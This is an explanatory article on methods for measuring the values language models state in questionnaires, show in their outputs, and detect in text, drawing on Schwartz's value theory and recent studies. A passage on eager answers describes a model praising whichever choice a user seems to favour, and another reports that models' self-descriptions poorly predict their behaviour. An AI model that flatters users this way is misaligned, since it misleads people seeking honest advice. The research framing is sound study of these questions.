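# Measuring the values a language model states and the values found in text

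## Values a model states, values its writing shows and values in any text

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Researchers who study the values of these models use the term "measuring values" for two different procedures. In one, the researcher gives the model a psychological questionnaire and scores its answers. In the other, a person or a program identifies the values expressed in a passage, whoever wrote it. A value here is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that guides choices across many situations and matters more to some people than to others.

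Suppose someone shows a model a social media post about a family who cook their late grandparents' recipes every New Year to honour them, and asks which value the post expresses. The model answers "tradition". This answer describes the post, and is some evidence that the model can recognise tradition in writing. But a model can recognise a value without holding it, just as an atheist can pick out the pious passages in a novel, so the answer is no evidence of whether the model itself values tradition.

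Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this separation in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each of the four possible actions served a different value. They told four models from 2024 and 2025, from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families, to pick the action that best served a named value. On average, the models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time. They did worst, at about 83.5%, on achievement and on benevolence, which is concern for the people close to oneself. Yet when ten models, including these four, filled in a questionnaire about themselves, benevolence ranked near the top and tradition, which the four had recognised more easily, ranked near the bottom. One weakness of the recognition figure is that GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the actions, but two human experts also found the intended action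 91.3% of the time in a sample of 50 questions.

### Three quantities

A model's *stated values* are the priorities it reports when someone asks it about itself. Its *shown values* are the priorities that appear in what it writes or chooses when nobody has asked about its values. A *text label* is a reader's or program's judgement that a passage expresses a given value.

| | Stated values | Shown values | Text label |
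|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Questions about the model itself, usually from a questionnaire | Many tasks or choices that do not mention the model's values | A passage and a list of values |
| What comes out | A rating or rank for each value | How often each value appears or wins across the tasks | The value or values in the passage, sometimes with a strength |
| Whose property it is | The model's, as it describes itself under that prompt | The model's, over that range of tasks | The passage's, as a particular reader takes it |
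| What would make it wrong | Ratings that shift with irrelevant wording, or that repeat a flattering self-description learned in training | Tasks that dictate the answer, or faulty labels on the output | A careful reader who knows the context and the definitions would reject it |

Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, treating the principles a model puts forward in reply to general prompts as its stated preferences and its decisions in concrete scenarios as its revealed ones. The distinction between the values a model states and the values its writing shows is similar. Labels for the values in a text have no counterpart in the economists' distinction, because labelling a passage doesn't reveal anyone's preferences.

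Measuring shown values depends on text labels, though, which is where the two are easiest to confuse. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gives a typical labelling instruction in its appendix. A language model receives the definition of one value, a situation and a response to that situation, and grades the response on a five-point scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". It must judge only the content of the response, including intentions and actions as well as phrases like "I value". Each grade labels a single text, so a researcher measuring shown values has to collect grades on many responses by the same model and see what recurs. Any labelling errors carry over into the result. Huang and colleagues instead labelled each action with a value before the model answered. A model's score for a value is the share of questions on which it chose an action with that label, minus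 the 10% expected from random choice.

In the table, a text label is the passage's property "as a particular reader takes it". Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to rate the values expressed in 5,211 posts from the social network X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters all agreed that it showed a strong concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they split over humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers, and others saw little humility in it. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid. If they are right, a label on such a post is incomplete without a note of who read it, and even with that note it gives no information about the writer.

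### A quotation, a villain and an eager answer

A user asks a model to summarise a news report in which a village elder insists that the young must keep the old customs. The summary quotes him, and "tradition" is a correct label for the quotation. It should not be counted among the model's shown values, because any faithful summary would have to include the elder's view. The model does have some choice about what else to include. If it summarised a hundred reports that gave equal room to elders and their critics, and repeatedly left out the critics, that pattern would be evidence about the model, even though no single quotation would be.

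If a user asks for a story and the model writes a usurper who tells a captive city that strength is the only law, "power" is the correct label for the speech. The speech shows that the model has the skill to write such a character on request. Roles can also affect questionnaire answers. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave a values questionnaire to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro (both 2023) and to four open models from 2024. In some runs they added an instruction to answer as a person who cares about, for example, obeying all rules and laws. With such instructions, the models produced a varied set of personas whose priorities were related to one another much as people's are, which did not happen with the plain questionnaire. A researcher who scores answers given in a role, such as the usurper's, is therefore measuring the character's values.

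An answer written to please the user is harder to interpret, because the model is speaking in its own voice. For example, a man writes that he has left a well-paid job to look after his mother, and asks whether he did right. The model praises his devotion. "Benevolence" is a fair label for that answer, but one answer is not enough to credit the model with the value, because a value by definition holds across situations. The model might also have praised the ambition of a man who kept the job and hired a nurse. This can be tested by sending the model both letters, and others like them, while varying which choice the writer seems to favour. If the praise always matches the writer's preference, the answers show a readiness to agree and little about benevolence. The evidence for a shown value is much stronger if the model keeps returning to the mother's welfare, even when the user would rather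 hear something else.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Most research on values in language models takes its list of values from the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In research on people, a scoping review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, also found that his theory was the most widely used model of values, appearing in 34 articles. Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral judgements by concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, appeared in 10. Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT's values with results from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys on subjects such as religion, family and politics.

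Schwartz defined values as "transsituational goals" that guide the lives of people or groups and vary in importance to them. Because values apply across situations, they differ from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a particular action or object. For example, disliking a new tax is an attitude, and wanting a stable society is a value that might lie behind it. Schwartz (2022) argues that the same basic values are likely to appear everywhere because they help people do three things every society needs: meet individuals' biological needs, coordinate with one another, and keep groups alive and well.

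Schwartz's original 1992 theory has ten values. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides the same range into nineteen narrower values and reports a test of this division on 6,059 people in ten countries. The values in both lists fall into four higher-order groups.

| Higher-order group | The ten values and their goals | Finer division in the nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself. Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Benevolence into caring and dependability; universalism into concern, tolerance and nature |
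| Conservation | Security: safety and stability. Conformity: restraint from acts that would upset others or break rules. Tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Security into personal and societal; conformity into interpersonal and rules |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources. Achievement: success by social standards | Power into dominance and resources |
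| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action. Stimulation: excitement and novelty. Hedonism: pleasure, a value partly in self-enhancement too | Self-direction into thought and action |

Two added values, humility and face, bring the total to nineteen. Humility lies between self-transcendence and conservation, and face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between conservation and self-enhancement.

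Earlier psychologists had also listed values, but Schwartz added a claim about how the values relate to each other. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The ten values, in order, are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share one wedge), benevolence, and universalism, which sits next to self-direction. A single act, such as a trip to a carnival, can serve both stimulation and hedonism, but an act can hardly serve both stimulation and security. People do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times. The circle is also a continuum, like a colour wheel, and the borders between values are partly a matter of convenience. Someone labelling text therefore makes a smaller error by mistaking benevolence for universalism than by mistaking it for power.

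Researchers can test this arrangement by collecting questionnaire answers from many people, calculating how strongly each pair of values goes together, and using a statistical procedure to place the values on a flat map, where those that rise and fall together lie close. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, did this with 53,472 people and 32 language versions of the questionnaire. On the pooled map, all nineteen values fell in the predicted order. When the groups were mapped separately, all 49 matched the pooled map on its first dimension, but only 40 matched it on the second, and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly departed from it there. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, later found that a Chinese version measured the nineteen values and the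 four groups of values consistently among 9,590 people. The circle is therefore well supported as a description of people, with some local exceptions. This evidence does not establish that a language model's answers must fall into the same shape, and the contrast between plain and role-playing prompts in Rozen and colleagues' work is a reason not to assume it.

Acts that serve one value tend to work against another, so the theory treats a value's importance as relative. Nearly everyone approves of nearly every value when asked about each alone. The usual instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), allows for this with an answer scale that has two options for "not like me" and four for degrees of "like me". Suppose Ana rates tradition 5 out of 6 and averages 5.2 over all items, while Ben rates it 4 and averages 3.4. Ana's rating is higher, but it is slightly below her own average,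 while Ben's is well above his. If both had to choose between an old custom and something else, the theory predicts that Ben would be the one to keep the custom. Researchers therefore subtract each respondent's average before comparing scores.

The resulting order is fairly regular among people. Schwartz and Cieciuch found benevolence, self-direction and universalism generally at the top, and tradition and power at the bottom. The post about the grandparents' recipes doesn't show how anyone ranks their values, because the family honours its dead without visibly giving anything up. The label "tradition" therefore shows only that the value is present. To infer priorities from text, a researcher needs many passages by one author, or passages in which values compete.

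### Terms for judging a measurement

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when irrelevant details change. If a model rates security 5.1 with the answer options in one order and 3.0 with the order reversed, the rating is unreliable. Another form of reliability is agreement between items meant to measure the same thing. Psychologists summarise this agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items become more strongly correlated. Schwartz and Cieciuch report an average alpha of 0.84 for the four higher-order groups and only 0.47 for humility. Part of that difference arises because longer scales tend to have higher alphas, and the PVQ has three items for humility but many more for each group.

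*Construct validity* is how far a score reflects the thing it is named after. A test of "benevolence" that measured politeness would lack it, however steady its results. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took texts from two collections with value labels: ValueNet, which people had labelled, and FULCRA, whose labelling relied on language models. They asked volunteers how similar each text was to their own thoughts, then checked whether, for example, the people who agreed with a text labelled "tradition" prized tradition. The labels passed this check for 5% of the sampled ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items. Han and colleagues conclude that the rest probably reflect the labellers' biases and stereotypes, which may be too harsh. Plenty of people who care little for tradition would like the post about the recipes, and the post would still express tradition. The finding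 leaves open whether the labels fit the texts, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use labelled sentences as questionnaire items, because agreeing with a sentence is a poor sign of holding the value it is labelled with.

*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the test. If a model rates benevolence highest in a questionnaire, it should more often recommend the benevolent course when a user brings it a dilemma. Huang and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with choices in dilemmas across ten models from 2024 and 2025 and found a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests, so the connection between stated and enacted values is loose in people too. Choosing among four written options still differs from behaviour in ordinary use, so these figures are best treated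 as a first indication.

A questionnaire can be highly reliable and still barely predict behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire about habits particular to language models, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. It measures traits rather than Schwartz values, but the same caution applies to value questionnaires. Reliability (alpha) was at least 0.93 on all five scales, yet the average correlation between the models' self-report scores and human ratings of their actual answers was 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) scored as far less guarded than the average model on the questionnaire, while human raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

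Two statistics recur in this field. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's rho, measures the agreement between two orderings. It runs from −1, when one ordering is the reverse of the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of things ranked and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Say that people order five values as benevolence, self-direction, security, tradition, power, and that a model gives self-direction, benevolence, security, power, tradition. Four of the values are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The statistic is blind to distance. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data the typical gap between caring for close others and freedom of action is about 0.2 points on the six-point scale, and that between tradition and dominance over people about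 0.7, yet swapping either pair costs a model exactly the same.

*Macro-F1* measures how accurately a value classifier (any dictionary, trained model or prompted language model that assigns value labels to text) labels text. Precision is the share of the assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the classifier found. The F1 score for each value is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all the values.

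In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, 40 express security and 4 express humility. A classifier finds 36 of the security posts and wrongly adds 4 others, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. It finds one of the humility posts and wrongly adds one other, for a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.33. Macro-F1, the mean of the two F1 scores, is about 0.62. Pooling the counts for both values would give an F1 of 0.86, because most of the counts come from the more common value. Plain accuracy is even more misleading. A classifier that never assigned humility to any post would be 96% accurate on humility but have an F1 of zero.

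## Giving a model a values questionnaire and scoring the answers

To measure a model's stated values, most researchers use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which psychologists give to people. Each item briefly describes an imaginary person (for example, "It is important to this person to be rich"), and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Before giving the questionnaire to a model, the researcher has to decide things that a human respondent takes for granted, such as who "me" refers to, and most of these decisions can change the scores.

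### Choosing the items

The questionnaire comes in versions of 21, 40 and 57 items. The 21-item version is the quickest, but it has only two or three items per value, so a one-point change on one item can move a score by half a point. The 40-item version has three to six items for each of the ten values, and the 57-item version has three for each of the nineteen. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave the two shorter versions to eight open models from 2024 and 2025. The 21-item version was a fair substitute for the 40-item version only for some models, as the rank correlation between the two resulting orders of values averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.94 for Gemma3 27B to 0.42 for GPT-OSS 20B.

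Most recent work on models uses the 40-item version. The 57-item version suits a study that needs a finer division of values. According to *AI and My Values* (2026), Schwartz supplies it free for academic research. Because it has three items per value, it is also easy to split. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) divides it into three blocks of 19, each with one item per value, so that the same people can answer three times without seeing an item twice. The same split would help in testing a model before and after a long conversation.

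Scores from different versions are not interchangeable, even where the values have the same name. In the 40-item version, the tradition items cover being humble and accepting one's lot as well as following custom and religion. The 57-item version scores humility separately. Models often rate humility well above custom, so the same model could look more traditional on the 40-item version than on the 57-item one. In one of Rozen and colleagues' runs of the longer version, for example, GPT-4 ranked humility 10th and tradition 17th.

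A few studies use other questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026), which compares its new benchmark with earlier ones, lists a test in which Zhang and Han gave 30 models the Schwartz Value Survey. Readers can easily mistake that survey for the long PVQ because both have 57 items, but the survey uses a nine-point scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tests 106 models with items from the World Values Survey. The researchers had to decide which of Schwartz's ten values each item counted for or against, a judgement the PVQ doesn't require.

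### Deciding who answers, and wording the instruction

A model can answer as itself or as a persona, a character that the researcher describes in the prompt. Answering as itself suits studies of how the model describes itself, while personas suit studies that use the model to stand in for people. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), for example, uses the 40-item PVQ along with tests of charitable giving and everyday behaviour in simulated populations.

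Even without a persona, "like me" is ambiguous when the respondent is a program. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) kept the human instruction unchanged, which makes comparison with people easiest, but each model may interpret "me" differently. Huang and colleagues used several wordings, including one about the model's "personality" or "inclinations", one about its reasoning patterns and decision-making tendencies, and one with an instruction to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state. Averaging over wordings is sensible, since none is clearly the right one. But two of the wordings also included the information that the test was based on Schwartz's values. Human respondents do not normally learn this beforehand, and knowing it makes it easier to give the expected answer.

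Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, went furthest in defining "me". They told ten models from 2025 and 2026 not to reply that they were AIs without feelings, but to judge whether each portrait matched the "behavioral guidelines" they were trained to follow, such as helpfulness, safety and neutrality, and to name the rule behind each rating. This is a good way to get usable answers, but it changes what the score means. The score now reflects the model's account of its training, and a portrait of somebody who always follows the rules will naturally fit those guidelines.

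### Presenting the items and repeating the test

The researcher can send all the items in one message or each in its own message. Sending them together is cheaper and lets each answer depend on the others, which Rozen and colleagues wanted because they were studying whether the answers from one session could have come from one person. Sending items separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, prevents an early rating from influencing a later one. Rozen and colleagues tried both methods on their two Llama models and found no significant difference. If the items are sent together, it is still worth shuffling them before each run, as Huang and colleagues did, so that no item always comes first.

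Language models are sensitive to the order of options, so reversing the answer scale can change their ratings. Song and colleagues therefore listed the options from high to low in one prompt and from low to high in another, and averaged the results. This cancels out a slight preference for whichever option comes first. But averaging can also hide a complete failure. A model that always picked the first option would give every portrait a 6 in one direction and a 1 in the other, and its average of 3.5 would look like a moderate opinion. Researchers should therefore compare the two sets of ratings before averaging them.

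The studies also word the portraits differently, though this matters less. The original items describe a man or a woman. Rozen and colleagues used the male form in half of their runs and the female form in the other half, according to the first version of their paper. Song and colleagues rewrote the items with "they".

The number of useful repeats depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word each time, so repeating a prompt mostly returns the same answers. Zhang and colleagues used temperature 0, so they ran each item once. At higher temperatures, repeating one prompt only measures the randomness of the model's sampling. Repeats are more informative if something irrelevant changes between them. Huang and colleagues ran five wordings ten times each, with the items in a new order every time.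 This gives 50 sets of answers per model and some idea of how much the scores depend on presentation.

### Handling refusals and unreadable answers

A program has to turn the reply into numbers, so most researchers prescribe a format. Huang and colleagues asked for item numbers and ratings in JSON, a standard data format, and Rozen and colleagues told their models not to explain their ratings. The models nearly always gave usable replies. The exception was Gemma 2 27B, which gave unusable replies at temperature 0 when told to answer as a person of a certain age, gender and occupation. Rozen and colleagues excluded that combination.

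A disclaimer followed by a rating is a bigger problem, because the program reads it without raising an error. Segerer gave the 40 items to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1 (2024 and 2025) and published some of their explanations. In response to an item about impressing others, DeepSeek wrote "As an AI, I don't have personal goals" and said that its purpose was to assist users. Gemini expressed much the same reservation, but added that its developers do judge its performance, and chose "a little like me". The two models described themselves in nearly the same way but converted that description into a number differently.

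This bears on Segerer's main finding, that DeepSeek rated power and achievement items lower than the other two models did. Segerer suggests that this fits the collectivist leaning of Chinese culture, but also notes that DeepSeek avoids presenting itself as an agent with ambitions. The explanations fit the second reading better. The estimate is also very uncertain. The regression coefficient is −2.08, with a 95% interval from −5.28 to −0.10, which only just excludes zero.

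Scoring a refusal as 1 would introduce the same problem into the data. It is better to treat refusals as missing and report how many there were for each value, since a model is more likely to refuse to respond to a portrait of a pleasure-seeker than to one of an honest friend.

### Averaging and centring

Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the ratings of the items that belong to each value, then subtracts the respondent's average over all items:

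centred score = mean rating for the value − mean rating over all items.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) applies this procedure to 959 people in the United States, and researchers use the same arithmetic for models.

Suppose model A's mean rating is 5.6 for benevolence and 5.2 for the whole questionnaire, and model B's is 5.0 for benevolence and 4.2 for the whole questionnaire. The centred scores are 5.6 − 5.2 = +0.4 for A and 5.0 − 4.2 = +0.8 for B, so centring reverses their order, as it did for Ana and Ben.

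Centring is particularly useful for models because they tend to rate everything high. Huang and colleagues found that the ten models they tested gave higher ratings overall than people did but ranked the values in a similar order. Without centring, a comparison with people would mostly reflect this difference in overall ratings.

A centred score does not measure how strongly a respondent endorses a value in absolute terms. As *Deflecting the Value Compass* points out, a respondent who rates every item 5 and one who rates every item 3 both show no priorities, so all their centred scores are zero. This can mislead a researcher who compares two versions of a model. If both versions rate benevolence 5.0, but the overall mean rises from 4.2 to 4.8, the centred score drops from +0.8 to +0.2, even though only the ratings of other values have changed. A report should therefore give the uncentred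 means as well.

Centring also cannot restore differences that were lost because the ratings stop at 6. Model A's overall mean is 5.2, so it could never score above +0.8 on any value. Something similar seems to have happened when Rozen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as people with various surnames. At temperature 0, six of the nineteen values scored +0.66, presumably because the model had given almost all of their items a 6. The data do not show which of the six it would rank first.

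In the 40-item version, universalism has six items and power has three, so universalism counts twice as heavily in the overall mean, and the ten centred scores do not average exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore centred the scores a second time, by subtracting the average of the ten value scores. After this step, a score of zero means that the value is as important as the average value. With either method, if one score rises, others have to fall, even if the model's answers about them have not changed.

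### Comparing six models with 53,472 people

Rozen and colleagues used centred scores to check whether models answer the 57-item PVQ as people do. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 2024. Each model answered under five prompts, 300 times per prompt at temperature 0 and 300 times per prompt at 0.7. The human data came from Schwartz and Cieciuch's study. Its participants were not a representative sample, but their ranking of values correlated at 0.79 with the ranking in representative samples from the European Social Survey.

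The *plain* prompt contained only the rating instructions. The other four added a line about who was answering. With the *value anchor* prompt, the model had to answer as a person who holds one value, described in a phrase from a different questionnaire, such as "being free to act independently". The *demographic* prompt gave a random age, gender, occupation and hobby. For the *persona* prompt, the model first wrote a character sketch of two or three sentences and then answered as that character. The *name* prompt gave a title and surname, such as Ms. Lopez or Mr. Hoffman, chosen from five ethnic groups.

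Rozen and colleagues first compared the models' ranking of the nineteen values with the human ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.8 for many combinations of prompt and model, and between 0.75 and 0.85 for the value anchor prompt. Caring for close others generally ranked high, and dominance over people ranked at or near the bottom. The main exception was GPT-4 with the plain prompt, which ranked obedience to rules first and caring for close others 18th, while people ranked them 16th and first. These two differences alone would lower a perfect Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.55.

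Consistent differences can remain even when the correlation is high. With the value anchor at temperature 0, all six models ranked humility and protecting nature higher than people do, and face (one's public image) lower. The list of anchors included an extra phrase about animal welfare, which may have raised nature's rank slightly.

The second test was whether the values form Schwartz's circle. Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of values across a model's 300 runs and drew the same kind of map that psychologists draw from human answers. They then rotated and shifted the model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, and added up the squared distances between the two positions of each value. A perfect match would score 0. These are the misfits at temperature 0:

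| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 0.16 | none | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The value anchor fits best in every row, although for GPT-4 a character the model invented does nearly as well. At temperature 0.7, the anchor no longer leads for two models. Gemma 2 27B does slightly better with the demographic prompt (0.15) than with the anchor (0.17), and GPT-4 scores 0.22 with either prompt.

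### Why one anchored value produces a circle

To measure the anchor's effect, Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores from all the runs at each distance around the circle from the anchored value. The anchored value scored highest, as one would expect of a model following instructions. Its neighbours also scored high, and scores fell towards the opposite side of the circle. The curve looked like a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

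A simplified calculation shows why this is enough to produce the human pattern. Place the nineteen values at equal distances around a circle, and write θᵢ for the angle of value i. Suppose that anchoring the model on value a changes its score for value i to

sᵢ = mᵢ + A cos(θᵢ − θₐ),

where mᵢ is the model's usual score for the value and A is the strength of the anchor's effect. Now use each value as the anchor once, and correlate the scores for values i and j across the runs. The usual scores are constants, so they drop out, and so does A. What remains is

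r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Neighbouring values are about 19 degrees apart, so their correlation is about 0.95. The correlation is close to 0 for values a quarter of the way round the circle and about −0.99 for nearly opposite values. A map based on these correlations is a circle with the values in the right order.

The calculation also explains why a model can pass one test and fail the other. The rank order depends on the usual scores mᵢ, while the circle depends on how scores move together between runs. For example, the ranks that Rozen and colleagues publish for Gemini 1.0 Pro with the name prompt at temperature 0 have a correlation of 0.84 with the human order, yet the model's misfit on the map is 0.71. Changing the surname barely altered which values Gemini rated highest, and the small changes in its scores did not follow the circle.

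For the same reason, a poor map under the plain prompt is weak evidence that a model's values are incoherent. The human data form a circle because the 53,472 people want different things. Three hundred runs of one model under one prompt are closer to one person answering 300 times, and correlations computed from nearly identical sets of answers mostly reflect noise. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, some values did not vary at all, so their correlations could not be calculated. Rozen and colleagues also found that models under this prompt rated items for the same value inconsistently. This is stronger evidence of incoherence, because a lack of variety between runs cannot explain it.

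The circle under the value anchor is evidence that the model knows how human values fit together, but the model could produce it without holding any of those values. The prompt named one value, and the model worked out how a person with that priority would rate the other eighteen. It could have learned the necessary relationships from its training text or from later fine-tuning.

Following work by Kovač and colleagues on how much context changes ChatGPT's answers, Rozen and colleagues argue that a language model can produce a whole population of respondents, each fairly coherent once the prompt has established who is speaking. Much early work instead treated a model as an individual with one set of values that a single questionnaire would reveal. Rozen and colleagues suspect that the answers to the plain prompt reflect accidents of the training data more than any coherent system. On this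 view, a claim such as "GPT-4 values conformity" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

### Typical profiles of models from 2025 and 2026

Later models give more regular answers even without a persona. Huang and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 from 2025. After the scores were centred, the models rated self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest and power, achievement and tradition lowest. None of them reproduced the strange order that GPT-4 gave under Rozen and colleagues' plain prompt. Most pairs of models had profiles that correlated above 0.85, and the only exception was Gemini, whose correlations averaged 0.70. A Chinese translation of the questionnaire gave almost the same profiles as the English one.

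The average of these profiles was also close to the average profile of 47 people in the United States, with a correlation of 0.91. This doesn't mean the models resemble a typical person, because individual people disagreed widely and some pairs had nearly opposite profiles. A user who prioritizes tradition and achievement would find none of the ten models whose answers showed the same priorities.

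The results for Segerer's three models broadly match this pattern. All three rated the self-transcendence values, benevolence and universalism, above the rest. They rated self-enhancement values lower, but the gap was large only for DeepSeek.

The ten models tested by Zhang and colleagues, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2026, give a different result for conformity. The paper does not print the questionnaire profile, but it reports the average change in six values between the questionnaire and a set of dilemmas, and the dilemma scores. Subtracting one from the other puts universalism about 2.0 points above the average value on the questionnaire, conformity about 1.4 above, benevolence about 1.0 above and self-direction about 0.2 above. Tradition is about 0.4 below the average and power about 1.8 below. These figures come from GPT-4o's scoring of the models' answers, which had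 an average correlation of 0.87 with the ratings that the models gave themselves.

Conformity outranks benevolence in Zhang and colleagues' study but was unremarkable in Huang and colleagues' study. The two studies tested different models, so the difference could be real. A more likely cause is that Zhang and colleagues told the models to compare each portrait with the guidelines they were trained to follow. A model that has just been reminded of its rules will closely match a portrait of a person who obeys rules when nobody is watching.

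Making a model choose between values also keeps it from rating everything high. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports forced choices for eight models. Every win for one value is a loss for another, so the results need no centring. Universalism came first for four of the models and security for the other four. Benevolence was usually third, and either power or hedonism came last. For Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), universalism won 92.2% of its comparisons and power won 5.3%. These results differ from Huang and colleagues' questionnaire results mainly in the high rank of security, which models did not rate highly in the questionnaire. Few portraits in a questionnaire set security against another value, so a model can give it a middling rating and still choose it when the two conflict.

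Grok 4.1 Fast (2025) was the least typical of the eight models. Security ranked first among its values, at 88.9%, and self-direction (76.9%) ranked above universalism (73.8%). It was the only model with power among its top five values.

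## Checking whether questionnaire scores are stable

A profile like Grok's is worth interpreting only if the model gives much the same profile after changes unrelated to values. A tester can run five checks for this with an ordinary questionnaire.

| Check | What the tester does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Gives each item with the scale running from high to low, then from low to high | Ratings follow an option's position instead of its meaning |
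| Wording | Gives each item in several paraphrases | A value moves up or down the ranking with the paraphrase |
| Repetition | Sends the same prompt many times | Gaps between values are no bigger than the spread between runs |
| Preceding conversation | Gives the questionnaire after chats on unrelated topics | The order of the values depends on the topic |
| Agreement among items | Compares the ratings of items for the same value | They agree no better than items for different values |

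### Reversing the answer scale

People are slightly sensitive to the order of answer options. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a 2024 American election survey, in which reversing the order of the answers to a question about attention to politics lowered the share choosing the first category by about 4.4 percentage points.

The effect on models can be much larger. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both 2024), 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between 15 countries on this scale was 0.114, about a third of a step on the original scale. Reversing the options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's ratings by more than that. In the worst case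 that Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, a small model kept only 19% of its answers to a sexism test after the options were reversed.

Khan and colleagues numbered the options, so reversing the scale changed both the position and the number of each answer. The number may matter more, since Zheng and colleagues, whose work *GYROval* reviews, found that models favor particular labels, such as "A", more than particular positions in the list. The PVQ prompt that Song and colleagues used has no labels, and the model has to reply with one of the six answer phrases. Leaving out labels removes one source of bias, but a tester still needs to present the answers in both orders.

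A preference for the first option can produce a false value score. Suppose a questionnaire has four items for each of ten values, and a model would normally rate every item 4. On the stimulation items, though, several ratings are almost equally probable, and the model's preference for the first option shifts its answer one point towards that option.

| | No pull | High to low | Low to high | Average of both orders |
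|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Each of the other nine values | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean of all items | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Centred score for stimulation | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

The model seems adventurous with the first scale and timid with the second. Averaging removes this error, but centring alone does not, because it only cancels a bias that affects all items equally.

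Averaging works this neatly because the two pulls are equal and opposite. A model might instead drop its usual answer altogether and take the first option in a share p of cases. The first option is worth 6 on one scale and 1 on the other, so the averaged rating is

(1 − p) × usual rating + p × 3.5.

With a usual rating of 2 and a p of 0.4, the two separate ratings are 3.6 and 1.6. Their average is 2.6, which makes the model look more moderate than it is. The gap between the two ratings is always 5p, so if this simple account of the bias is right, the tester can use the gap to calculate p and then the usual rating of 2.

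### Rewording the items

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested models on 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question from the World Values Survey. The models' answers sometimes changed depending on whether "God" was capitalized or how "organisation" was spelled. The wording of the answer options also mattered, with models consistently preferring "somewhat important" to "moderately important".

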